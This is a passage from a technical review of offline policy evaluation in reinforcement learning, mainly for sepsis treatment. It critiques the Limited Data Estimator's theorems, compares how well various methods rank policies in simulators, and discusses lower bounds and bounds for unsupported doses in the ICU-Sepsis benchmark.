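2. Getting such data requires frequent interaction with the environment, which in medicine means treating many patients.
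3. In medicine, and in other work that depends on human feedback, analysts can't interact that often.
4. Estimates of a policy's value are therefore unreliable.
5. Analysts can still rank policies, so they should do that instead.

### Where ergodicity matters in the argument

Some guarantees, such as those for state weighting, assume ergodicity. But the methods that Dereventsov and colleagues compare are for single decisions, so they involve no chain that could be ergodic. The guarantees for these methods require independent patients, and those for importance weighting also require overlap. Such data are "ergodic" only in the loose sense that the average over the records approaches the true average as the number of records grows. This is the law of large numbers, which holds for independent patients even if all of them die.

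Frequent interaction gives analysts more data about a process, but no definition of ergodicity requires it, because whether a process is ergodic doesn't depend on how much data they record. Dereventsov and colleagues also cite Huang's paper on restarting episodes as evidence that nobody can guarantee ergodicity, but Huang doubts the assumption mainly for processes that never restart.

Hospitals can't freely try untested policies, so their records are small, uneven or both. Neither problem is a failure of ergodicity. Adding patients soon makes up for a small sample, but it adds little evidence about a drug that doctors rarely give.

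The error that results from a small sample is random, although Dereventsov and colleagues describe it as a bias towards the distribution of the historical data. Importance weighting with known probabilities is unbiased at any sample size. In one of their own simulations, with a single record per state, the average error of importance weighting was less than 1% of the difference between the best and worst policies, while the standard deviation of its errors was 14% of that difference.

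The last step of the argument is the most useful, and it doesn't depend on ergodicity. An error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount doesn't change their order. Suppose that two policies' values differ by 0.05 and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the better policy has the higher estimate about 76% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 99%. Policies that choose the same treatment for most patients will usually share much of their error. But when the errors are unrelated, a comparison is less precise than a single estimate because it combines two errors.

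### The Limited Data Estimator

Dereventsov and colleagues designed the Limited Data Estimator for such comparisons. For $N$ records of single decisions, it is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{LDE}}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\big(r_n-\hat r(s_n,a_n)\big)\,\pi(a_n\mid s_n)+\sum_{a}\hat r(s_n,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_n)\Big]$$

The baseline $\hat r$ is a rough prediction of the reward. The formula is the doubly robust estimator for one decision, except that it multiplies by $\pi(a_n\mid s_n)$ instead of the ratio $\pi(a_n\mid s_n)/\pi_b(a_n\mid s_n)$, so it doesn't need the clinicians' probabilities. Dereventsov and colleagues argue that a small data set can't show how the recorded actions are distributed anyway. In their experiments, the baseline is the average recorded reward for every state and action.

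Six of the ten patients in the earlier example survived, so the baseline is 0.6. The estimator gives a value of 63.6% for the target policy, which uses the vasopressor with probability 0.8, and 58.8% for the clinicians' own policy. Importance weighting gave 70% and 60%. The order is the same, but the gap is now about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

The theory assumes that, in every recorded state, each possible set of actions is equally likely to be the set that the records contain, so no action is more likely than another to appear. Dereventsov and colleagues call this assumption mild and say that a behaviour policy that explores enough will generally satisfy it. Sepsis records don't satisfy it, however, because clinicians are less likely to give patients with normal blood pressure a high dose of vasopressor than none.

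If the behaviour policy chooses every action with equal probability, the missing division does not change a ranking, because it would multiply every correction by the same number. Dereventsov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator and the doubly robust one rank policies identically in this case. Their estimator can do better when some actions are more common purely by chance, since it avoids the noise from large weights. But when clinicians have reasons for preferring some treatments, the estimator cannot correct for those preferences.

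### Checking the theorems

#### Whether the estimator is unbiased

A small example contradicts the first theorem, which states that the estimator is unbiased under the assumption about logged actions. Suppose there is one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of zero. The target policy always takes the rewarded action, so its true value is 1. If the records contain only one action, it is equally likely to be the rewarded one, which gives an estimate of 1, or the other, which gives 0, so the estimate averages 0.5. If the records contain both actions, the estimate is $(1+0)/2$, which is also 0.5.

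The proof in the appendix replaces an average over all the actions with their sum, which drops a factor of $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With that factor restored, and the same number of records in each state, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{LDE}}(\pi)\big]=B(\pi)+\frac{V(\pi)-B(\pi)}{|A|}$$

where $B(\pi)$ is the value that the baseline predicts for the policy. With two treatments, the estimate moves only halfway from the baseline's prediction to the true value on average. With 25 treatments, it moves 4% of the way. The bias is also visible in the paper's simulations. With a zero baseline and one record per state, the estimates were too low by about 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies.

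This bias doesn't affect rankings if the baseline predicts the same reward for every action, because all the estimates shrink towards that number and keep their order. But Dereventsov and colleagues also suggest using fitted reward models as baselines, and write that the choice of baseline seems to matter little for comparing policies. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.70 and 0.60, but a fitted model predicts 0.60 and 0.65. With 25 treatments, the expected estimates are 0.604 and 0.648, so the worse policy tends to rank first, and adding records makes this wrong ranking more likely.

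#### How many records a ranking needs

The other main theorem concerns the probability that the estimator ranks two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ correctly:

$$p\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\mathcal D|^2\,\big(V(\pi)-V(\mu)\big)^2}{8\,|A|^4R^2}\right)$$

$|\mathcal D|$ is the number of records, and $R$ is the largest distance between the average baseline and any possible reward. For a gap of 0.05 between the policies, with $R=1$, a guarantee of 95% requires

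$$|\mathcal D|=\frac{|A|^2\sqrt{8\ln 20}}{0.05}\approx 98\,|A|^2$$

This comes to about 390 records for two treatments and about 61,000 for the 25 dose combinations used in sepsis studies. A typical sepsis data set has about 20,000 patients, so it would be too small to rank two such policies by a single decision even if the theorem were right.

The exponent in the theorem grows with the square of the number of records, which is suspicious because the exponent in standard bounds for independent records grows in proportion to their number.

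The square comes from the way the proof treats the data. Suppose the records contain $m$ of the $n$ possible actions in each state. The proof adds up what these actions contribute to the difference between the two policies. The expected sum is $m/n$ times the true gap, so it grows with $m$. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a bounded random quantity is likely to fall from its average. But it treats the whole sum as a single random draw with a fixed range, not as many independent observations. The exponent becomes

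$$\frac{m^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\big(V(\pi)-V(\mu)\big)^2}{8R^2}$$

Since the data set contains at most one record of each action in each state, $m$ can't exceed $n$. For a gap of 0.05 and $R=1$, the guaranteed probability of a correct ranking is therefore never more than 0.03%. Even for the largest possible gap, it is only 39%, less than the 50% chance of guessing correctly.

The main text has $|A|^4$ in the denominator because it replaces $m/n$ with $|\mathcal D|/|A|^2$. These two ratios are equal only if there are as many states as actions. But two states and two actions allow at most four records, not 390, and 25 states and 25 actions allow at most 625, not 61,000.

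The published formula also fails on data with more states. Suppose a study has 400 patients, each of whom counts as a separate state. Of these, 190 would survive on either of two drugs, and another 190 would die on either. The other 20 would survive only on drug A, so the survival rates are 52.5% with drug A and 47.5% with drug B. Each patient is assigned one drug by coin flip, and the baseline is zero. According to the formula, the estimator ranks drug A first with probability at least 95%. The actual probability is about 75%, because chance determines how many of the 190 patients who would survive anyway get each drug.

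### How uneven records reverse a ranking

Suppose doctors treated 100 similar patients, giving drug A to one, drug B to 50 and drug C to 49, and scored each result from 0 to 1. The average score, 0.506, is the baseline. For a policy of always giving one drug, the estimator multiplies that drug's advantage over the baseline by the drug's share of the records, then adds the product to the baseline.

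| Drug | Times given | True mean score | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | $0.506+0.01\times0.394$ | 0.51 |
| B | 50 | 0.7 | $0.506+0.50\times0.194$ | 0.60 |
| C | 49 | 0.3 | $0.506-0.49\times0.206$ | 0.41 |

Drug A is the best but ranks below drug B, and treating more patients in the same proportions would not change that. Caution about drug A is reasonable when only one patient has received it. But if doctors had treated 100,000 patients, 1,000 would have received drug A, which is enough to show clearly that it is better, and the estimates would still be 0.51 for drug A and 0.60 for drug B. If drug C kept its share of the records, drug A would need about 16% of them to rank first.

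The estimator thus favours treatments that are already common, as long as they do better than average. Importance weighting would rank the drugs correctly in the larger data set, because it divides by how often doctors gave each one. In the smaller data set, its estimate for drug A would depend entirely on one patient.

### The experiments

Dereventsov and colleagues tested the estimator in three settings, including an artificial problem with 100 states and 100 actions. In that problem, they compared random pairs of policies and measured the correlation between the true and estimated differences in value. With one record per state, the correlation was 0.36 for the Limited Data Estimator, 0.23 for the doubly robust method and 0.17 for importance weighting. With ten records per state, these rose to 0.76, 0.59 and 0.46. Leaving out the weights therefore helped a good deal when data were scarce.

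On a scale where the best and worst policies differ by 1, the errors in the estimated values had a standard deviation of 0.127 when the gap between the policies was 0.25, compared with 0.233 for the doubly robust method. But the policies' true values appear to have had a standard deviation of about 0.125, so giving every policy the average recorded reward would have been just as accurate.

They also compared programs that sort examples into categories, using five public data sets of 214 to 4,177 examples. A program earned a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The records contained one randomly chosen label for each example and whether it was correct. In each test, they ranked ten programs and measured the share of pairs they had put in the correct order, so guessing would score about 50%. The Limited Data Estimator scored between 84% and nearly 100% and beat both weighted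 methods on all five data sets. But a simpler version with a zero baseline scored within one percentage point of it on four of them.

These conditions suit an estimator without weights, because some labels were more common than others only as a result of a random draw unrelated to which label was correct. Clinicians, however, choose a treatment because they expect it to help, so common and rare treatments differ for medical reasons.

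The remaining tests used simulated robots. In each of eight tasks, the researchers ranked five policies, and the table shows the percentage of policy pairs they put in the correct order.

| Task | Limited Data Estimator | Doubly robust | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 82% | 78% | 79% |
| Swinging a pendulum up | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Reaching with an arm | 71% | 68% | 67% |
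| Two-legged walker | 70% | 63% | 62% |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 88% | 87% | 75% |
| One-legged hopper | 73% | 67% | 61% |
| Humanoid | 76% | 88% | 88% |

The new estimator did best in six tasks, lost narrowly in the half-cheetah task and lost by 12 points in the humanoid task. The main text reports only four of the wins, and both losses are in the appendix.

A robot's run lasts up to 100 steps, so the researchers treated the whole run as one action. They replaced the action's probability with a measure of how closely the recorded movements match those the policy would have chosen. But the records consisted of one run from each of the five policies being ranked. A policy's choices closely match its own run, so its estimate depends largely on how well it did in that run. In a hospital, this would be like trying each policy on one patient and then ranking the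 policies. The experiment doesn't test what analysts can learn about a policy that nobody has followed.

### Ranking can be as hard as estimating

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy takes no less data than estimating the policies' values.

The proof turns a method for choosing between policies into a method for estimating their values. Suppose an analyst has a method that reliably picks the better of any two policies, and wants to estimate the survival rate under a new one. The analyst uses the method to compare the new policy with an imaginary alternative whose survival rate is known to be 50%. If the method picks the new policy, the next alternative has a survival rate of 75%, and otherwise 25%. Each comparison halves the range of possible survival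 rates, so five comparisons narrow it to about three percentage points. If the method needed only a few records, estimating the survival rate would also need only a few.

It follows that known limits on estimation also apply to choosing. With $|A|$ actions, $H$ steps and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, the number of trajectories needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{|A|^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

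apart from constants and slowly growing factors. For a stay of 14 steps, this is about 8,000 times as many as for a single decision if there are two treatments, and more than $10^{18}$ times as many if there are 25.

The imaginary alternative has a known value, so comparing the new policy with it cancels none of the error in the new policy's estimate. A hospital faces a similar problem when it compares a new policy with current care, because it can read the survival rate under current care from its records. Ranking is most likely to need less data when the candidate policies mostly choose the same treatments, because their estimates then share errors.

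Choosing the best policy is sometimes easy even when estimating the policies' values is hard. If all the candidates have the same value, for example, any choice is correct. Choosing is never much harder than estimating, because an analyst with accurate estimates can pick the policy with the highest one. With fitted Q evaluation, neither problem requires exponentially many records if the data cover what every candidate would do and the fitted functions can represent the true values.

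Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also used fitted Q evaluation to rank 90 policies on data from Atari video games. The estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true scores, even though the designers of the data had intended it to be reasonable to learn from.

### How well rankings match the truth in simulators

Researchers can check a ranking in a simulator because they can find each policy's true value there. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for sepsis. Each simulated patient was described by four vital signs and whether they had diabetes. The treatments were antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, in any combination, and the reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies with different settings, then ranked them using data from 10,000 simulated patients whose treatments had been chosen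 at random.

They measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true values, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The last column of the table converts this correlation into the approximate share of pairs in the correct order, assuming the values follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Rank correlation | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 | 86% |
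| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | 77% |
| Simulation with a model learned from the records | 0.66 | 74% |
| Doubly robust, using fitted Q values | 0.64 | 73% |

The learned model's results suggest that poor estimates can still give a useful ranking. The model assigned almost every policy a value near zero but put about three quarters of the pairs of policies in the right order. Weighted importance sampling sometimes gave estimates close to −1 for policies whose true values were positive, but it generally separated good policies from bad ones. The values that the learning algorithm assigned to its own policies were much less useful for ranking, with a rank correlation below 0.3.

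Tang and Wiens also measured regret, the difference in true value between the best policy and the one a method selects. The doubly robust method's regret was sometimes above 0.5, equivalent to roughly 25 percentage points of survival. But for every method, the five highest-ranked policies nearly always included one close to the best. These methods may therefore be more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing a single policy.

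Fitted Q evaluation has to fit a new series of models for each policy, which takes a lot of computation. Tang and Wiens reduced the work by using weighted importance sampling to select 24 of the 96 policies and fitted Q evaluation to choose among those. This did about as well as using fitted Q evaluation on all 96, except when only 500 patients were available. With so few patients, importance sampling was probably too noisy to select the right 24.

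The simulator was much easier to learn from than a hospital's records would be. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, which gave every action ample overlap and ruled out confounding, and the data included the patient's whole state. The 96 policies ranged from barely trained to well trained, so their differences were easier to detect than those between several good candidates would be. Regret increased slightly when the simulated doctors mostly gave the best available treatment instead of choosing at random.

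#### When policies depart from the records

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested methods on two collections of simulated robot tasks. In the first, the data covered the possible states and actions well, and the policies were trained on those same data. In the second, some of the data came from narrow sources such as expert demonstrations, and the policies were trained separately. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first collection and 0.25 in the second. By the same conversion, about 75% and 58% of pairs were in the correct order.

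No method was reliable across all the data sets. In the harder collection, fitted Q evaluation estimated policies' values most accurately, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. In some tasks in the easier collection, fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated the value of poor policies, which would be dangerous in medicine.

Fu and colleagues also included two methods that estimate visit ratios, as state weighting does. In the easier collection, these did significantly worse than fitted Q evaluation and learned models. Avoiding the curse of horizon was evidently not enough to produce good rankings.

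The same pattern appears in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Rank correlations were above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, but quite low on the hardest tasks for an algorithm without this restriction. This also made it difficult to rank policies from all the algorithms together, which an analyst would usually want to do.

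Analysts can now achieve better correlations on Fu and colleagues' benchmark than those from 2021. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes a type of learned model from 2024 as the state of the art on that benchmark and reports that it significantly outperforms earlier methods. But the benchmark's tasks involve robots, and a better model of a robot's movements may not help with patients whose records omit part of their condition.

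#### Simulated diseases with hidden states

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) is a benchmark that includes this difficulty. Each simulated disease has 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms that only partly reveal the state. A patient receives up to eight treatments in succession, and the largest possible reward is 100. The data come from simulated trials that assign treatments at random but favour those with higher expected rewards.

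They trained seven policies for each of eight diseases and estimated their values from 131,072 test patients, over 45 times as many as the 2,876 in the largest real trial of this kind. The table compares true average rewards in one disease with the typical error of weighted importance sampling across all eight. The first column names the learning algorithms.

| Policy | True average reward | Typical error of the estimate |
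|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 7.2 | 61.4 |
| Imitation of the recorded treatment | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| AWAC | 30.1 | 4.3 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 36.2 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| DQN | 77.0 | 10.9 |
| CQL | 79.4 | 10.7 |

The estimates were accurate only for imitation and AWAC, the two policies most likely to choose the recorded treatment, and neither was close to being the best policy. The errors for other policies were large even with so many patients, because few of the recorded treatment sequences matched what those policies would have done.

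Hargrave and colleagues didn't report how well their estimates ranked policies, but the errors they reported in value were too different to cancel when comparing two policies. The typical error was 35.0 for IQL and 10.9 for DQN, so the two errors must typically have differed by at least 24 points, while the true rewards in this disease differed by half a point. An analyst couldn't have relied on these estimates to choose between the two policies. The study didn't test fitted Q evaluation, which ranked policies best in the sepsis simulator.

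#### Newer tests

Few newer studies compare rankings with known results. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, concludes that researchers still evaluate policies inconsistently and urgently need a standard way to do it.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compared four policies for gathering information about requests for prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. The paper reports that the estimated rankings agree with the results of running the policies. But weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation ranked different policies first, so at least one of them must be wrong about the best policy. Both methods agreed on which two policies were worst. This suggests that estimated rankings are better for eliminating poor policies than for identifying the best one, although a comparison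 of only four policies is weak evidence.

*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes a two-stage test in which researchers screen policies using doubly robust estimates, then run the policies in a simulation to check the screening. The simulated environment is the same one that produced the records, so the test measures how well screening works under the best conditions. It can't show what happens if patients or their responses change.

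*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) addresses a narrower question. It evaluates a health-coaching chatbot one reply at a time and does not claim to estimate long-term value without bias. Evaluating single replies does not require assuming ergodicity and avoids multiplying weights over a conversation. But a reply that users like may make them less likely to exercise next month, and a ranking based on single replies would not count that effect.

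Most of these tests used simulators. Gao and colleagues tested nine standard methods with real students, and none selected the best teaching policy.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best candidate is good enough to use. Hargrave and colleagues retrained their four best algorithms on data from fewer patients and compared the policies with a simulated standard of care. None of the policies beat it until the algorithms had data from 2,048 patients. With fewer, choosing the best of the four would still have given patients worse care than the standard. The ranking therefore has to include current care, and before replacing it a hospital would also want a lower limit on the improvement.

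## Bounds on a policy's value in place of a single number

A lower bound on a policy's value has to allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records grows. It also has to allow for the possibility that the records contain nothing about some outcomes, which more records of the same kind would not fix.

Suppose 80% of patients survive on a common drug. A new policy would give that drug to 90% of patients and an untried drug to the other 10%. With 100 recorded patients, the 80% estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 10,000 the margin is less than one point. But nobody knows how patients fare on the untried drug. If everyone given it dies, survival under the policy is $0.9\times80\%$, or 72%, and if they all live it is 82%. More records of the common drug would not narrow this range.

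### Lower bounds from weighted patients

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, dealt with sampling error by calculating a number that lies below the policy's true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The simplest version rescales each patient's total reward $G_i$ to lie between 0 and 1, takes the importance-weighted average and subtracts a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

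$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $b$ is the largest value that $w_iG_i$ could possibly take.

*Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof that this kind of interval is valid. The proof covers complete episodes and doesn't assume ergodicity, but it requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, which a hospital can only estimate. The paper's example is insulin dosing before meals, with each day as a separate episode. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent episodes, and one patient's successive days may not be independent.

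The bound remains valid without overlap because rescaled rewards are never negative, so leaving out part of what the policy would do can only lower the estimate. In the example with the untried drug, every recorded patient took the common drug and has a weight of 0.9, so the weighted average is 72%. This would be the policy's survival rate if everyone on the untried drug died. Weighted importance sampling lacks this guarantee because it divides by the sum of the weights, which raises the estimate to 80%, as if the untried drug worked as well as the common one.

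#### Why the bound fails over long stays

The margin is proportional to $b$, and $b$ grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In the earlier vasopressor example, each decision can double a patient's weight.

| Decisions | Largest weight | Margin with 20,000 patients | Patients needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.017 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.28 | 610,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 142 | 160 billion |

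A survival rate lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 142 makes the bound worthless.

Thomas and colleagues improved on this by capping the weighted rewards at some number $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If $Y_i$ is the smaller of $w_iG_i$ and $c$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the $Y_i$, the new bound is

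$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The margin now depends on the cap $c$ instead of $b$. A low cap discards too much of the average and a high one widens the margin, so they used a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to calculate the bound.

They tested the bound on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley in 20 steps. From 100,000 trajectories, they estimated the new policy's value at 0.191. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and capping the weighted rewards gave 0.154.

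This is a big improvement, but not enough for sepsis. Suppose 80% of patients survive whatever the treatment, and the records cover 20,000 patients with 14 decisions each. In the vasopressor example, the best cap is then about 76, which typically gives a lower bound of about 36% survival. That is too low to show that the new policy is even close to current care.

Thomas and colleagues' other test shows how much data a small improvement requires. They used a simulator, built from a large company's website data, in which a program chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The new policy raised the expected number of clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086. Establishing any improvement with 95% confidence took two million trajectories, 100 times as many as a typical sepsis data set contains, and the lower bound was then only 0.077.

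#### Approximate bounds

Most analysts accept less certainty. Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people assume that the estimate's error follows a normal distribution. Another option is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples from the recorded patients, with repetition, recalculates the estimate for each sample and takes a low percentile of the results. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), earlier work had shown that this can reduce the data required by a factor of about ten. The paper combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment to reduce the data required further.

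Both shortcuts are least reliable when a few rare patients should carry much of the weight. If the sample includes none of them, resampling cannot add them, and the interval will be narrow but may miss the policy's true value.

### Intervals from uncertain transition probabilities

Wang and colleagues account for uncertainty in the individual steps, which avoids multiplying weights. For each state, they take the frequencies of each action and next state from the records. They then consider every set of probabilities within a certain distance of those frequencies, and find the lowest and highest discounted value that the target policy could have under any of them.

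They measure the distance by how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The permitted distance for state $s$ is

$$\rho_s=D\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_s}{n_s}}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of recorded steps that start in $s$, $D$ is the largest distance between any two outcomes, and $\tau_s$ depends on the desired confidence. Four times as many records halve the distance.

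The relapsing patients illustrate the idea, with a long-run average instead of a discounted value and with simple margins of error. In the earlier records, relapsed patients recovered in half of 1,250 months with the drug, and well patients relapsed in 10% of 7,500 months. At these rates, always giving the drug keeps patients well in an estimated 83.3% of months. The 95% margins are about 2.8 percentage points for recovery and 0.7 for relapse. The lower bound of the interval is 81.5%, which assumes that recovery is really 47.2% and relapse 10.7%. The upper bound is 85.0%, which assumes that recovery is 52.8% and relapse 9.3%.

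This calculation assumes that both probabilities are wrong in the most harmful direction at once. An interval that allowed independent errors to partly cancel would run from 82.1% to 84.5%. The difference grows with the number of states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their interval is too wide by a factor of roughly the square root of that number, or about 27 for the AI Clinician's 750 states. They accept the extra width because the worst case is much easier to compute when each state is treated separately.

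The theorem gives a minimum probability that the interval contains the policy's true value, apart from a small correction that shrinks in proportion to $1/n_s$. It requires enough records in every state, and the required number rises as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies this number by about 27. The theorem also assumes ergodicity, overlap, and that the analyst knows the action ratios or can estimate them accurately.

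#### Tests on a simulated illness

One of their two test problems has five levels of illness, a death state and three drug levels. Death is absorbing, which violates their ergodicity assumption, but that assumption matters less with discounting, and they used $\gamma=0.95$. They also avoided random treatment in the records because it would have made two of the illness levels too rare.

The tests used 300 trajectories of 300 steps as the standard amount of data, varied the number and length of trajectories, and were each repeated 200 times. The nominal 95% intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time with about 220 trajectories or fewer, or with trajectories of about 400 steps or fewer. Even 220 trajectories of 300 steps provide 66,000 steps for only six states. By comparison, a sepsis data set of 20,000 patients has about 280,000 steps for 18,750 combinations of state and dose,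 or about 15 per combination.

Wang and colleagues also use their method for a future that differs from the past. The permitted distance then stays fixed however much data the analyst has, because more records from the old hospital can't show how the new one differs. They tested this by making the future transition probabilities slightly different from those that produced the records. But they knew the policy's true future value and chose the distance so that the lower limit would fall below it. A hospital wouldn't know that value, so it would have to guess how much conditions might change.

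### Rare treatments in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark

In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin study what we can conclude about treatments that hardly appear in the records. They use ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark in which Gross calculated survival rates. Its designers estimated the effect of a dose in a particular state only if clinicians had given that dose in that state more than 20 times. This left 2,238 supported combinations of state and dose, and the designers had to invent transition probabilities for the other 87%.

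By default, the benchmark uses the "mean rule", under which an unsupported dose acts like the average of the supported doses in the same state. The software also offers a "terminate rule", under which any unsupported dose kills the patient. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a policy of choosing doses at random has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule and 0.01 under the terminate rule. Gross's finding that at least 63.3% of patients survive under every policy must therefore depend on how the benchmark handles unsupported doses.

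#### The lower bound and the assumption-free upper bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient receives at least one unsupported dose under the policy. Let $L$ be the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving one. Both depend only on the supported doses, so they are the same whatever the unsupported doses do. If $q$ is the survival rate among patients who do receive an unsupported dose, the policy's value is

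$$V=L+p\,q$$

The records leave $q$ open, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$L\ \le\ V\ \le\ L+p$$

The terminate rule sets $q$ to zero and gives the lower limit. The upper limit comes from assuming that every patient who receives an unsupported dose survives.

Alif and colleagues apply this to a policy from BCQ, a learning algorithm designed to stay close to recorded treatments. The version they tested still gives at least one unsupported dose to 13.3% of patients. The lower limit on the policy's value is 0.705, so the upper limit is $0.705+0.133=0.838$.

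#### The upper bound without hidden benefit

The mean rule gives the same policy a value of 0.802. This is an upper limit if unsupported doses have "no hidden benefit", meaning that giving such a dose once, and then following the policy as the mean rule models it, leads to survival no more often than the average supported dose would.

This gives an upper limit because the mean-rule model's forecast of a patient's survival, updated after every step, never rises on average. At admission, the average forecast is 0.802. After a supported dose, it stays the same on average, because the model has the right probabilities for those doses. After an unsupported dose, it stays the same or falls on average, because the dose has no hidden benefit. At the end of the stay, the forecast is 1 for a survivor and 0 for a patient who died, so its average is the true survival rate, which therefore can't be above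 0.802.

Alif and colleagues express the difference exactly:

$$V_{\text{mean}}-V=\sum_s c(s)\sum_{a\ \text{unsupported}}\pi(a\mid s)\big[\bar u(s)-u(s,a)\big]$$

Here $c(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the true probabilities, $\bar u(s)$ is the average of the mean-rule forecast after the average supported dose, and $u(s,a)$ is its average after the true effect of dose $a$. If there is no hidden benefit, no bracket is negative. The interval from 0.705 to 0.802 can't be narrower under that assumption, because every value in it is possible. Each one occurs at some extra risk of death between 0 and 1 if every unsupported dose carries that risk but otherwise acts like the average supported dose.

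The assumption is reasonable when doctors avoid a dose because it works badly. It is doubtful when the dose was new or doctors reserved it for unusual patients. It also rules out the possibility that current practice neglects something useful, which is one of the main reasons to learn a policy from data.

#### Which comparisons survive

Alif and colleagues certify one policy as better than another if the lower limit on its value is above the upper limit on the other's. Only the worse policy's upper limit depends on the assumption about hidden benefit, because the better policy's lower limit holds without it.

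| Policy | Patients given an unsupported dose | Lower limit | Upper limit, no hidden benefit | Upper limit, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported doses | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, supported doses only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

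The best policy beats unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, since 0.875 is above 0.838. If there is no hidden benefit, restricted BCQ also beats unrestricted BCQ, but only by 0.002. Alif and colleagues measure how fragile such a result is by its breakdown value, the share of the largest possible hidden benefit at which the result no longer holds. For unrestricted BCQ, the largest possible benefit is $0.838-0.802$, or about 0.037. Restricted BCQ's advantage disappears at about 5% of that, when unsupported doses raise survival by 0.2 percentage points.

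They then compared policies from 20 learning methods, trained on 50 simulated data sets. Without the assumption, they could certify only 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy used unsupported doses. With it, they could certify 46.3%, but this fell to 24.9% when they allowed for a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. Half of the certified claims that needed the assumption failed when they allowed for 9% of that benefit or less. With the assumption, they certified 72.9% of all comparisons, mostly because many were between two policies that never used unsupported doses.

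Without the assumption, no policy could be certified as better than the clinicians, or even than random doses. The interval for the clinicians' own survival rate, 0.416 to 0.892, is wide partly because the analysis used only the benchmark. Each unsupported dose is rare, but together they make up 12% of clinicians' decisions, and almost half of patients receive at least one. An analyst with the original records could count how many of those patients survived. The clinicians' survival rate would then have only sampling error, and these bounds would be unnecessary.

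The cut-off of 20 also discards some evidence. If 15 of 20 patients survived after a particular dose, a standard 95% interval for the survival rate runs from 51% to 91%. This is wide, but much narrower than the 0% to 100% range of the assumption-free bounds.

#### Checks in simulators

To find out how often certified claims are wrong, Alif and colleagues used the sepsis simulator from Tang and Wiens's study. When they kept the true probabilities for supported treatments, none of the 152,237 certified claims was wrong. Of these, 110,330 could not have been wrong because they didn't need the assumption. The other 41,907 do test the assumption, but only 11,766 of them compared policies that still differed after the researchers merged those with identical values.

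The simulator makes the assumption more likely to hold, because its doctors usually choose the best treatment and the treatments they neglect are mostly worse. But certified claims were also correct when the simulated doctors rarely gave vasopressors, even though these could help.

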